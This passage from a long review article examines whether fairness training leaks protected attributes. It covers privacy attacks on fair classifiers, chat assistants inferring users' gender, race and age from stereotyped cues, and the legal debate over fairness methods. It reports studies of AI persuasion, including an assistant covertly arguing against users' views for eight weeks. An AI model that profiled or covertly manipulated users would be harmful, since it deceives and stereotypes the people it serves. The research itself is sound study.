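The selected neurons were concentrated in later layers, while inserting race awareness worked best in early ones. We would expect this order if the model first recognizes race and then suppresses the stereotype. Nobody has yet shown this link, but both studies used the same Llama model, so a researcher could test it by inserting the racial representations and checking whether these neurons respond.

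### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have run the same probe for group membership on a chat model before and after training aimed specifically at fairness. The closest match is Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's work on BERT and RoBERTa.

Studies of chat models have supplied parts of the comparison between models before and after fairness training. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to give less biased answers about gender. Their accuracy on a bias test covering nine attributes rose by an average of 14.5%, 7.6% and 3.7% respectively, but this test doesn't measure how easily a probe could read gender from the models. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for fairness and, as a separate method, used repeated projection to remove gender from the model's last layer. The projection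 method begins by training a classifier to detect gender. Training that classifier on both the original and fine-tuned models would come close to the full comparison, although the study's classifiers learned from word pairs such as "king" and "queen" rather than descriptions of people.

Researchers have used probes to compare base and aligned models for a different kind of bias. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined how hints in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, sway a model. Alignment made the internal signal of this influence three to five times as strong. The paper notes that alignment might simply make models more sensitive to instructions. Its partial answer is that the aligned models represented all seven biases about equally well, including five that don't involve an instruction. The same objection would apply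 to a comparison of probes for race or gender in base and aligned models.

Olmo-3 could be used to separate the effect of training examples about race and gender from the effect of learning to follow instructions, because its alignment data are public and Wang and colleagues have already classified the safety examples. By their percentages, about 6,400 of those examples mention gender and about 5,600 mention race. A developer could repeat the alignment training with these examples replaced by the same number of neutral ones, then run identical probes on both versions of the model. Any difference in how easily the probes can detect race or gender would come from the replaced examples.

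## What fair models reveal about people's protected attributes

A probe shows what a researcher with full access to a model can read from it. Most outsiders see much less, and whether an attacker can infer people's gender from a fair model can depend on how much of it they see. Under demographic parity, yes-or-no decisions alone don't help anyone guess a person's group. Scores, internal representations, older versions of the model and training records can reveal more.

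### What the attacker sees

Suppose a lender shares its credit model's results with a marketing partner, but not the applications. The partner might receive only the decisions, or the scores behind them. Researchers call this black-box access. An employee of the lender, or anyone who downloads a model with public weights, has white-box access and can also read the model's internal representations. Customers who use a service for years may see outputs from several versions of its model.

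Attribute inference can target a new applicant or someone in the training data. Membership inference means determining whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which can itself be sensitive, for instance if the model was trained on records of an addiction clinic's patients. A distribution inference attack targets a property of the whole training set, such as the share of women in it.

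*On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) counts an attack as a privacy risk only if it reveals something the attacker could not have learned without the model. By this standard, many attacks on face classifiers matter less than their accuracy suggests, because an attacker who has the photograph can usually recognize the person's gender from it directly. The risk is greater when scores or representations are shared without the original input, as in the lender's case.

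### What parity hides

In the hiring example, a model picks 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. An attacker who sees only the decisions does best by guessing that everyone selected is a man and everyone rejected is a woman. This is right for 60% of the men and 60% of the women. Aalmoes and colleagues prove the general rule:

best attack accuracy = ½ · (1 + gap in selection rates)

Accuracy here is the average of the percentage of men and the percentage of women whom the attacker identifies correctly, so random guessing gives 50%. A gap of zero also gives 50%, and a gap of 0.2 gives 60%. The rule holds for any model and dataset, including a network whose last layer separates women from men almost perfectly.

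Their experiments agree with the theorem. The attack identified race with 56% accuracy and sex with 58% from an ordinary model's yes-or-no predictions of high income. It identified sex with 78% accuracy from predictions of whether people in photographs were over 35. Training for parity brought the attacks' accuracy close to 50%, but it also reduced the models' own accuracy by 15% on the income data and 5% on medical care data.

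Parity ensures only that the decision by itself doesn't reveal a person's group. The work on erasure showed that an attacker who also knows whether the person is qualified can sometimes work out their gender.

### Scores, tolerances and equal error rates

A model can select groups at equal rates and still give them different scores. Suppose a model accepts half of the men and half of the women, but gives every accepted man a score of 0.9, every accepted woman 0.6 and everyone else 0.2. The scores identify the gender of everyone who was accepted, even though the decisions alone reveal nothing about gender. To hide gender from an attacker who sees scores, the model must have the same distribution of scores for men and women.

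Adversarial training can aim for this by giving the adversary the model's scores. In experiments by Aalmoes and colleagues, it lowered the accuracy of an attack that inferred sex and race from income scores. Accuracy fell from 68% for sex and 61% for race to nearly 50% for both. The protection also held when they trained a model on census records from Alabama and gave the attacker records from other states. Again, the models became noticeably less accurate.

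Equal error rates protect less. A model that selects exactly the 60 qualified men and 40 qualified women makes no errors in either group, yet its decisions still let the attacker reach 60%. For a model with equal error rates, the proof by Aalmoes and colleagues implies that

best attack accuracy = ½ + ½ · (difference in shares qualified) · (difference in acceptance rates between qualified and unqualified people)

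Suppose the share of qualified people differs by 20 percentage points between the groups, and the model accepts 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in each. The attacker's accuracy is then ½ + ½ · 0.2 · 0.6 = 56%. The attacker does no better than chance only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or the model accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

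An earlier paper by the same team was less reassuring. *DIKAIOS* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) audited two fairness methods on five datasets while varying the minority group's share of the data. The attack's success changed considerably with that share, and the pattern differed between datasets. The team did not find a cause, and warned developers not to assume that a fair model leaks little about protected attributes.

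The two papers can both be right, partly because *DIKAIOS* used a looser test of fairness. A model passed if one group's selection rate was at least 80% of the other's. Rates of 50% and 40% meet this standard, as do rates of 10% and 8%, but an attacker guessing group membership can reach 55% accuracy with the first pair and only 51% with the second. *DIKAIOS* also used attacks on scores, which can differ between groups even when selection rates match. Finally, its audits are meant to show the worst case, in which the model receives the protected attribute as an input, so a model that doesn't receive it may leak less.

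### Inside a fair model

In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked the same face classifiers from several positions. They trained networks on photographs in which one group outnumbered the other nine to one, then applied a fairness method that blends examples from the two groups. In a network that detects smiles, this cut the gap in error rates between women and men from 21.7 to 5.6 percentage points. The test photographs were split evenly between the groups, so a random guess at a person's group would be right half the time.

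| Attack accuracy (Tian and colleagues) | Biased model | Fair model | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from smile scores (CelebA) | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| Gender, from internal representations (CelebA) | 83.4% | 82.9% | 87.6% |
| Race, from scores for gender (FairFace) | 61.0% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Race, from internal representations (FairFace) | 64.9% | 63.6% | 77.4% |
| Membership, from smile scores (CelebA) | 59.8% | 53.2% | 60.6% |

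The first two columns show that the fair network's smile scores were useless to an attacker guessing gender, but its internal representations still revealed gender for 83% of the photographs. Fairness training barely changed that figure, whereas the parity penalty in the earlier face experiments raised it. Someone who checked only the scores would conclude that the fair network protects gender well.

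### Comparing a fair model with its predecessor

The last column of the table shows results for an attacker who has the outputs of both the biased and the fair model. On CelebA, this attacker could identify gender from smile scores 75% of the time, although neither model's scores alone were much use.

Comparing the models helps reveal group membership because fairness training tends to move the groups' scores in different directions. Suppose it raises one woman's score from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers one man's from 0.7 to 0.6. The fair model gives them the same score, but the direction of each change indicates which person is the woman. Tian and colleagues found that the attack generally worked better when the two models differed more in fairness. A more thorough correction can therefore make group membership harder to infer from the new scores alone but easier to infer by comparing the models.

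The advantage of comparing the fair and biased models' scores varied. On FairFace, an attacker who compared them identified gender correctly only 53.4% of the time, against 51.9% using the biased model alone. Some of the gain may also be unrelated to fairness, since two different models usually provide more information than one. Repeating the attack with two ordinary models, trained separately, would show how much of the gain is.

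An outsider could plausibly get both sets of scores. Companies update models to correct bias, and someone who recorded a service's outputs before the update could compare them with the new ones. Collaborators on a project may have access to several versions. Withholding the old model's outputs would prevent the comparison, except by people who have already recorded them. Publishing decisions without scores would also help, though a doctor or a lender may need the scores.

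Tian and colleagues also tested differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record can change the model much. With strong noise, the comparison correctly identified gender from CelebA scores 57.3% of the time instead of 75.2%. It was still correct 67.1% of the time when it used internal representations. More noise also made the networks worse at detecting smiles.

### Working backward from a fairness rule

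Knowing that a model satisfies parity can help an attacker infer which groups the people in its training data belong to, even without access to the model's scores or internal state. Suppose a company trains a hiring model on six applicants, and the model accepts three and rejects three. The attacker knows these decisions and knows that the six include at least one woman and one man, so there are 62 possible ways to assign genders to them. If the attacker also learns that the model accepts women and men at exactly the same rate, half of the women must be among the accepted applicants, and only 18 assignments remain.

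The attacker can use this to correct a first guess. Suppose the applicants' other details suggest that A, D and E are women. The model would then accept one of three women and two of three men. That violates parity, so at least one guess is wrong. Relabeling D or E as a man, or B or C as a woman, restores equal rates. The attacker changes whichever of these four guesses was least certain.

This is consistent with the theorem about parity. An attacker still learns nothing about a person's gender from the decision about that person alone, but one who has guessed everyone's gender can check whether the guesses fit the decisions as a whole.

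Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, tested the idea on three sets of US census records, each with tens of thousands of people. Their attacker has every column of the training data except the protected attribute, the model's decisions, and a separate sample in which the attribute is recorded. The attacker trains a classifier on that sample to make a first guess at each person's attribute. The attacker then corrects these guesses by finding the set of changes that satisfies the fairness rule with the smallest total penalty, where changing a more confident guess carries a larger penalty.

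| Protected attribute guessed correctly (Ferry and colleagues) | First guess | After applying parity |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, income data | 81.4% | 85.8% |
| Age (youngest quarter or older), health insurance data | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Race (White or other), income data | 71.5% | 76.4% |

The first guess already used the model's decisions, so the improvement comes from knowing the rule. These models used post-processing with a separate cutoff for each group. When Ferry and colleagues enforced fairness during training instead, the guesses improved by similar amounts, up to about 6 points, and improved more when the rule allowed a smaller gap.

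Requiring equal error rates can also make people's protected attributes easier to infer. Requiring women and men, or White and other applicants, to be wrongly accepted at the same rate raised the accuracy of inferring race from 68.8% to 73.5%. Equal opportunity raised it only from 68.5% to 68.9%, because that rule covers only people with the positive outcome, a minority in these records.

Keeping the fairness rule secret offers little protection. The attack needs only the rule and the size of the permitted gap, not the training method, so it can work even if Aalmoes and colleagues are right to object that companies are unlikely to disclose how they made a model fair. Ferry and colleagues had the attacker estimate the rule and the gap by checking which kind of gap was smallest on the separate sample. The attacker correctly identified parity in 80% to 100% of the runs, depending on the dataset,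 and then guessed race correctly 75.4% of the time, only one percentage point less than when the rule was known.

They argue that differential privacy wouldn't help much either, because it limits the influence of individual records, while parity is a property of whole groups. The more important limitation of the attack is that the attacker must already have the company's training records with only one column missing. Few outsiders do, though a contractor or research partner who received the data with race removed would.

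This attack works even if the model has learned nothing about how to recognize a group. The developer used the group labels to enforce the rule, so the decisions and the rule together reveal some information about those labels.

### Who was in the training data

Membership attacks work because models tend to be more confident about people they were trained on. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), by Chang and Shokri, was the first study to report that fairness training makes these attacks more successful. It mainly used decision trees, which sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions. To satisfy a fairness rule, a flexible model may fit members of a small group more closely, and so memorize more about them.

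Tian and colleagues found the opposite for image networks. Fairness training made the smile detector less confident about most of its training photographs, and the accuracy of the membership attack fell from 59.8% to 53.2%. Accuracy rose to 60.6% when the attack compared the fair model with the biased one, but few individuals were at much risk even then. When the attack was restricted to wrongly flagging only one in a thousand people outside the training data, the comparison identified 1.2% of the people in it, up from 0.6% using the biased model alone.

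A broader audit suggests that neither result holds for fairness training in general. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, tested five fairness methods on tables of lending, criminal justice, law school and health care data. Some methods reduced the privacy risk for particular groups and others shifted it between groups, depending on the type of model. But across the datasets, members of small groups were consistently easier to identify as having been in the training data.

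Their explanation is that the influence of one person's record on what a model learns about a group is proportional to 1/n, where n is the group's size. Removing one person from a group of 20 takes away a twentieth of the evidence about that group, whereas removing one from a group of 2,000 hardly matters. This assumes that the model learns about the groups more or less separately.

Reweighting, a fairness method that gives records from underrepresented groups more weight in training, can raise or lower the risk. The extra weight gives each of those records more influence on the model, which helps the attacker. But it can also make the model better at classifying the group as a whole, so that it depends less on any one member. Which effect is larger depends on the data.

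Differential privacy reliably made membership attacks less successful in this audit, but it also reduced the model's accuracy to nearly random for some small groups. The method adds the same noise for everyone, and a small group has less data to outweigh it. People in small groups, who are the most exposed to the attacks, can therefore also lose the most accuracy.

Knowing whether a person's data was used to train a model can be a clue to a protected attribute. But Aalmoes and colleagues cite research showing that this works only when membership attacks are highly effective, and the attacks on the smile detector were not.

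### The makeup of the training data

An attacker may also want to know which groups a company's data came from. A model trained only on men will often be less accurate for women, so comparing its accuracy on the two groups can reveal which group it was trained on. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (Naidu, 2026) trained models on a single group, then continued training them on the other group with a penalty for unequal error rates. The second round of training also included some of the original records to prevent the models from forgetting the first group.

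The accuracy gap shrank in five of six tests. For income predictions, it fell from 14.3 to 2.5 percentage points between the sexes and from 15.3 to 3.7 between White people and others. The exception was a test on reoffending data, where the gap started small and rose from 2.0 to 3.4 points.

Naidu attributes the protection to the fairness penalty and proves that smaller differences in error rates limit how much the model's rate of positive predictions can differ between the two populations. But the extra training also added people from the missing group, which could have narrowed the accuracy gap even without a penalty. The proof also doesn't rule out an accuracy gap, which can remain when the outcome is more common in one group than in the other. The experiments don't cover attackers who can inspect the model's weights.

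## Chat assistants that infer who the user is

The attacks on classifiers require someone to collect a model's outputs and analyze them. A chat assistant can infer a user's gender, age or education directly, because it reads everything the user types and has learned from text by millions of other people. It could use the guess to give more suitable advice, but also to stereotype or manipulate the user. There is now plenty of evidence that assistants make such guesses, but very little on whether fairness training makes those guesses more accurate.

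### Why predicting text rewards guessing the author

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word, which depends partly on who is writing. Suppose women follow "my" with "husband" 5% of the time and men 0.5% of the time. If the writer is equally likely to be a woman or a man, the best estimate of the chance of "husband" is 2.75%. If earlier sentences make it 90% likely that the writer is a woman, the best estimate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 4.55%. A network that picks up clues to gender therefore predicts text better, although nobody gave it gender labels or asked it to profile writers.

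*Language Models Model Us*, a forum post, tested how well GPT-3.5 could infer personal traits from writing. The model was given about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles from 2012, after the researchers had excluded profiles with words that give away the writer's gender. It correctly identified gender for 86% of the writers, ethnicity for 82% and college education for 79%. A baseline that used only how common each group was scored 50%, 60% and 56%. The model did worse than the baseline on sexual orientation, at 67% against 93%, because it labeled many straight people as gay or bisexual.

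### Reading and changing the estimate

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues built a prototype dashboard that showed people a chatbot's running estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. To make these estimates, they trained linear probes on conversations in which a language model played users with known traits. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, according to the summary in *Language Models Model Us*. With 19 real users, average accuracy rose from about 55% to 80% as the chat went on, though the users could see the estimates and may have changed how they wrote. Users could also correct the estimates by editing the model's internal state. In a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found directions for the same four traits in the internal states of several open-weight chatbots.

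When a model plays a female user, it tends to rely on stereotypes, so probes trained on such conversations can't separate the user's gender from the user's tastes. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) avoided this problem by training probes only on introductions in which users either stated their group or revealed nothing about it. They then applied the probes to scripted conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits.

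After six rounds on stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified the user of Gemma 2 9B as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Classification was more accurate when users stated their identity, but when they gave their gender and then discussed interests stereotypical of another, the probe on Llama still assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

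Asking the models directly, for instance "What is my race?", revealed little about these estimates, since at most 2% of the answers named the stereotyped group. Indirect requests revealed more. When asked for a story about a festival "from my culture" after a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote one with Korean street food and K-pop.

Names and jobs have similar effects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on messages in which users stated their gender, race and class, then tested them on messages that gave only a name. For Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, the probes predicted the typical gender of first names with an AUC of 0.989 and the typical race of surnames with an AUC of 0.984. When users mentioned only a job, the gender estimate correlated with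 the share of women in that occupation, at 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. Adding or subtracting the gender direction changed the first names the models guessed for the user, so the models can use this information.

Smaller details of writing also affect what a model infers about the user. *What gives you away*, another forum post, made 520 pairs of messages that differed in one feature and measured how each edit changed the probes' estimates on Llama-3.2-3B. Adding one emoji changed the gender estimate in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. More complex grammar raised the estimate of education, while typos and missing punctuation lowered it. The pattern was similar in three other models.

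The direction of these changes is more reliable than the baseline. The gender probe gave a neutral message a 94% chance of coming from a man, and adding "as a mum of three" lowered that only to about 50%. Part of this skew toward men may be an error in the probe, but the model also answered "male" 78% of the time when asked to guess after one neutral message.

### How accurate the guesses are

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early test, gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight traits of each user, including age, sex, location and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, with its best result on sex (97.8%) and its worst on income (62.5%). Given an invented comment complaining about waiting for a "hook turn", GPT-4 recognized the phrase as a traffic maneuver particular to Melbourne. Commercial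 anonymizing software removed direct mentions of places, but GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86% to 55%.

The researchers determined the correct answers in that test by reading the profiles themselves, and they kept only traits they were fairly certain of. The 85.5% therefore measures agreement with careful human readers about people who had revealed something about themselves, not the chance of guessing correctly about a random user.

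Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages that stated demographic facts and asked Llama-3.3-70B to infer those facts from the remaining messages. The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. That is about 76% overall, compared with 66% for labelling everyone a man. It chose the correct age bracket, out of four, for about half of the users, but for none of those aged 45 or over.

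Country was easier to infer, but the model still recognized only 53% of Pakistani users, compared with 95% of Indian users. It often placed the others in the United States or Britain. In its written explanations, the model treated technical questions as a sign of a male or Western user and fluent English as a sign of an American. Even after explicit statements of identity were removed, then, the model still profiled many users correctly, and it profiled others incorrectly.

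Accuracy also varies widely among recent models. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness, by people aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal. In one version of the task, the models matched the answers to three given combinations of age and gender, where guessing would get a third right on average. In the other, they estimated the ages without options.

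| Model (Lee) | Answers matched to the right author | Correct estimates of the 17-year-old's age |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 0% |

The last three models did no better than chance at the matching task, yet reported average confidence of 73% to 88%. The three texts show that a fluent, confident guess may be based on little more than the assumption that formal writers are older. They are too few to establish how often models misjudge people's ages, especially since they go against stereotype.

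### Whether users get different answers

The hiring experiments concern fairness to people whom a model evaluates. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) studied fairness to the person using the chatbot, who is more likely to be writing a résumé than screening other people's. ChatGPT can store a user's name for later chats, so the researchers varied the name and found that the distribution of responses changed with it. Even differences that no single user would notice could reinforce stereotypes across hundreds of millions of people.

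Later work found clearer differences in career advice. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti gave GPT-5 a user's favorite sports, presented as memories from earlier chats, and had it choose between stereotypically male and female occupations. It recommended the male occupation 82.7% of the time when the sports were associated with men and 62.5% when they were associated with women. When users instead asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined more than 98% of the time and asked for more context.

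An interest in a sport could be relevant to a career regardless of gender, so this gap doesn't prove that GPT-5 inferred gender first. Names are a less ambiguous test. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, suggested dance and Zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names as to users with male-sounding ones, and jiu-jitsu and powerlifting more than twice as often to users with male-sounding names.

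A chat model can also give similar answers to users whose expertise it estimates differently. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction that separates statements by experts from statements by novices in three chat models. They then had users ask professional questions and add a remark such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm low income". Remarks about race, gender and income shifted the models' estimates of the user's expertise. Income also affected how complex the answers were, but race and gender had little effect on complexity. The evidence on race and gender is not entirely clear, because the caption of the main results chart reports no significant differences for them.

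The expertise estimate can affect decisions. In a hiring task, Gemma-2-2B recommended 49.6% of candidates without intervention, 74.6% when Fuentes and Mueller pushed its representation towards expertise, and 24.8% when they pushed it away from expertise. A bias in that estimate could therefore affect one task even if it has no visible effect in another.

### Whether knowing the user helps persuade them

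A model could exploit these estimates by choosing arguments to suit the person. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi et al., 2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4, with 150 debates per condition, and some opponents received demographic information about them. The odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.7% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human. Against GPT-4 without it, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

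If 30% of people reached some level of agreement after debating a human, raising the odds by 81.7% would bring this to about 44%. The uncertainty range for the effect is 26% to 161%, which would bring it to between 35% and 53%. Both results use human opponents as the comparison. Dividing one by the other suggests that the personal data itself raised the odds by about 50%, but one significant result and one nonsignificant result don't establish that the two differ.

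Hackenburg and colleagues reached a less alarming conclusion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which analyzed 91,000 persuasive conversations. They personalized the models in three ways:

- They put the person's initial opinion, and the reasons for it, in the prompt.
- They trained models on conversations that included this information and nine facts such as age, gender and party.
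- They trained a second model to pick the most persuasive reply for each person, using all of these data.

Personalization had a small effect compared with the gains from larger models and further training. The number of checkable facts a model included in the conversation mattered more. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in this earlier work, telling a model to persuade with information increased its effect by 2.26 percentage points over a plain instruction.

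The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they measured persuasion differently and gave the models different information. The much larger one deserves more weight on whether personal data makes a model more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports a similar split in the wider literature, where some studies find that messages tailored to someone's personality or values can beat generic ones, while other large studies find little advantage over a strong generic prompt.

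A chatbot can persuade people without a detailed profile of them, but it needs an opportunity to do so. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a custom assistant for everyday use. For some, the assistant argued against their existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support in a hypothetical vote. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

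Four in ten people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to encourage it. The assistant had access to each person's opinion, and many participants had imported a summary of their preferences from another chatbot. But the experiment didn't compare personalized with generic arguments, so it can't show how much that information helped. It also tested only one policy. A chatbot that someone consults about money or health would have more chances to influence those decisions.

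A user's demographics may be less dangerous for a model to infer than what the user believes and how trusting they are. *Language Models Model Us* compares a deceptive AI to a con artist, who must know both of these things about a victim to stay believable. Gender and age are poor substitutes for that knowledge, and researchers measure them mainly because datasets record them.

### How much fairness training adds

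A model can acquire most of its ability to infer who a user is before any fairness training. *Language Models Model Us* recounts that GPT-4's base version identified the blogger Gwern by name, with 92% confidence, from a 300-word comment. Gwern is an unusually easy case because he has written a great deal online. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found more general evidence in OLMo 2, an open model whose training text is public. The gender it associated with an occupation correlated at 0.795 with the share of women among people described in that occupation in the training text.

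Stereotypes, which models draw on when guessing who a user is, also strengthen during pretraining, before alignment begins. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 1B's preference for stereotypical sentences rose over the first 66,200 steps, from 57% to 67% for gender and from 53% to 57% for race, where 50% means no preference. The benchmark is noisy, since an untrained network should score 50%, and it doesn't test whether a model can identify anyone.

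Alignment could add to a model's ability to infer group membership or make existing knowledge easier to use. In the Llama 3 experiments, which support this possibility, the aligned model registered racially typical names as racial far more strongly than the base model did. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) suggests the opposite for a different task, predicting how people from particular groups would judge a text. Telling the model which group to consider improved the predictions of 10 of 11 base models but only 5 of 12 instruction-tuned ones, and on average it had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned models.

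That task measures how well models use an identity they are given, not how well they infer one, and instruction tuning covers much more than fairness. The results are still evidence against the idea that alignment makes models better at everything involving demographic groups. In the studies above, alignment most visibly affects what models disclose. GPT-5 declined to give advice based on a stated gender, and the models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested rarely named a stereotyped group when asked directly. A model could do either without changing its estimate of the user's group. None of these studies measures how well a model guesses the same people's traits before and after fairness training, so how much the training adds to that ability remains unknown.

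### When an assistant needs to know

Some people object that an assistant has to notice identity to treat users well. An eight-year-old needs a different explanation of gravity than a physics graduate does, and some medicines are unsafe during pregnancy. The experiments that restored race awareness in Llama 3 suggest that recognizing a group can also help a model avoid a stereotype.

This is a good argument for using what people disclose but a weaker one for guessing. A medical assistant that relied on the guesses in Zaman and Garimella's study would have failed to recognize half of the women. Asking the user takes one question and avoids that error. A guess may still help the assistant decide whether to ask, or choose a simpler explanation when a mistake would do little harm.

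Neplenbroek and colleagues accept that personalization can benefit users but argue that it shouldn't rely on stereotypes alone. They tried to enforce this by steering the models' internal estimates of the user's group. When users had stated their group, steering towards it worked well. By the end of the conversation, the models treated that group as the most likely in more than 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. When users hadn't stated a group, the researchers steered towards "no information" instead. This generally failed, and the models' answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

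## Rules and safeguards for models that need to know the group

A lender that wants to check whether its model approves Black and White applicants at the same rate has to know or estimate each applicant's race. Privacy law restricts how the lender can collect or infer that information, and anti-discrimination law restricts how the lender can use it. Training a group-blind model doesn't avoid the conflict, because the developer still needs group labels for the training data and the finished model may estimate the group from its inputs.

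### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because they belong to a protected group. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a substantial disadvantage. A warehouse that refuses to hire women commits disparate treatment. One that makes applicants for desk jobs lift 50 kilograms may be liable for disparate impact, because the test would exclude more women than men.

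Correcting a disparate impact can itself involve disparate treatment. The 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids a lower cutoff for women on an employment test, for instance, even as affirmative action. Fairness training looks like a way around the ban, because the finished model never receives anyone's sex and applies one cutoff to everybody. Lohaus and colleagues argue that some networks trained for parity commit disparate treatment anyway:

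1. Disparate treatment can rest on an inferred trait. It doesn't matter whether an employer reads an applicant's race on a form or guesses it from a photograph. They cite *Hunt v. Cromartie*, a 1999 Supreme Court case about location as a proxy for race.
2. Their two-headed face classifier commits disparate treatment by design, because it adjusts each score by an estimate of the person's gender, so a woman and a man with the same score can get opposite decisions. Courts accept this kind of pattern, in which similar people systematically fare better or worse depending on a protected trait, as indirect evidence of intent.
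3. Some networks trained with a parity penalty or massaging make nearly the same decisions as the two-headed classifier. Since the legal test concerns systematic behavior, it should give the same answer for both.

The third step is the most open to challenge. It depends on how closely the two-headed model imitates a particular network, and the evidence of close imitation was strong for attractiveness but inconclusive for smiling. The cited cases also date from 1994 to 2009 and don't concern neural networks.

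Lohaus and colleagues concede that a developer would have one narrow defense. Equal scores show that two people are similarly situated only if the scores measure something relevant, so the developer could argue that the original labels were biased and that a woman and a man with the same score were never comparable. The legal scholar Michael Selmi similarly suggested that in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about a promotion test for firefighters, the city should have challenged how well the test predicted performance. The developer's defense would be stronger for a network trained on annotators' opinions of attractiveness than for one trained on loan repayments.

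### Replies from legal scholars

Other scholars disagree about whether using group labels in training is lawful. According to Lohaus and colleagues, Joshua Kroll and coauthors consider it legally safer to build fairness into a model from the start than to adjust its scores afterwards. Lohaus and colleagues object that this view relies on nobody knowing how the trained model reaches its decisions. Once tests show that the model adjusts for inferred gender, the distinction between the two approaches is harder to defend.

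Deborah Hellman and Jason Bent both emphasize intent but reach different conclusions. Hellman argues that a decision-maker may sometimes lawfully use a protected trait, even at the moment of decision. Bent argues that combining race labels with any fairness constraint shows an intent to treat races differently, even if the developer doesn't use the labels after training, so the network's internal state hardly matters to his argument.

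Bent also proposes comparing the decisions of models trained with and without the constraint, and counting any changed decision as evidence of different treatment. Lohaus and colleagues reply that retraining a network from a different random start also changes some decisions, so one person's changed result proves little. A plaintiff would need a systematic pattern across many people. Lohaus and colleagues also cite Pauline Kim's discussion of how poorly defined the "unfair" model in such a comparison is. If several equally good models would have reached different decisions about an applicant, it's hard to say which decision the applicant was entitled to.

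Lohaus and colleagues take a position between Kroll's and Bent's. They think many fairness rules are probably lawful, especially those that require a model to be about equally accurate for every group. Following Kroll, they note that the court in *Ricci* seemed unconcerned about the use of race to check whether a test worked equally well for all groups. Their objection is strongest when the ordinary model has a large gap in selection rates and the developer enforces parity strictly. They conclude that Congress or the courts should explicitly allow fairness methods, since the ones they tested are unlikely to be suitable under current US law. Their middle position is more convincing than a blanket rule in either direction, given how much the networks in their experiments differed.

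### Federal policy since 2025

Disparate-impact liability gave US developers a legal reason to equalize outcomes, but federal agencies have been abandoning it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible in Executive Order 14281, according to Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funding. In January 2026 the housing department proposed removing its own disparate-impact rules, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

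Lending rules followed in April 2026. The CFPB, which had used BISG to check lenders, adopted a final rule to stop applying disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law on discrimination in lending (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, 2026). The rule took effect on July 21. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the agency's interpretation.

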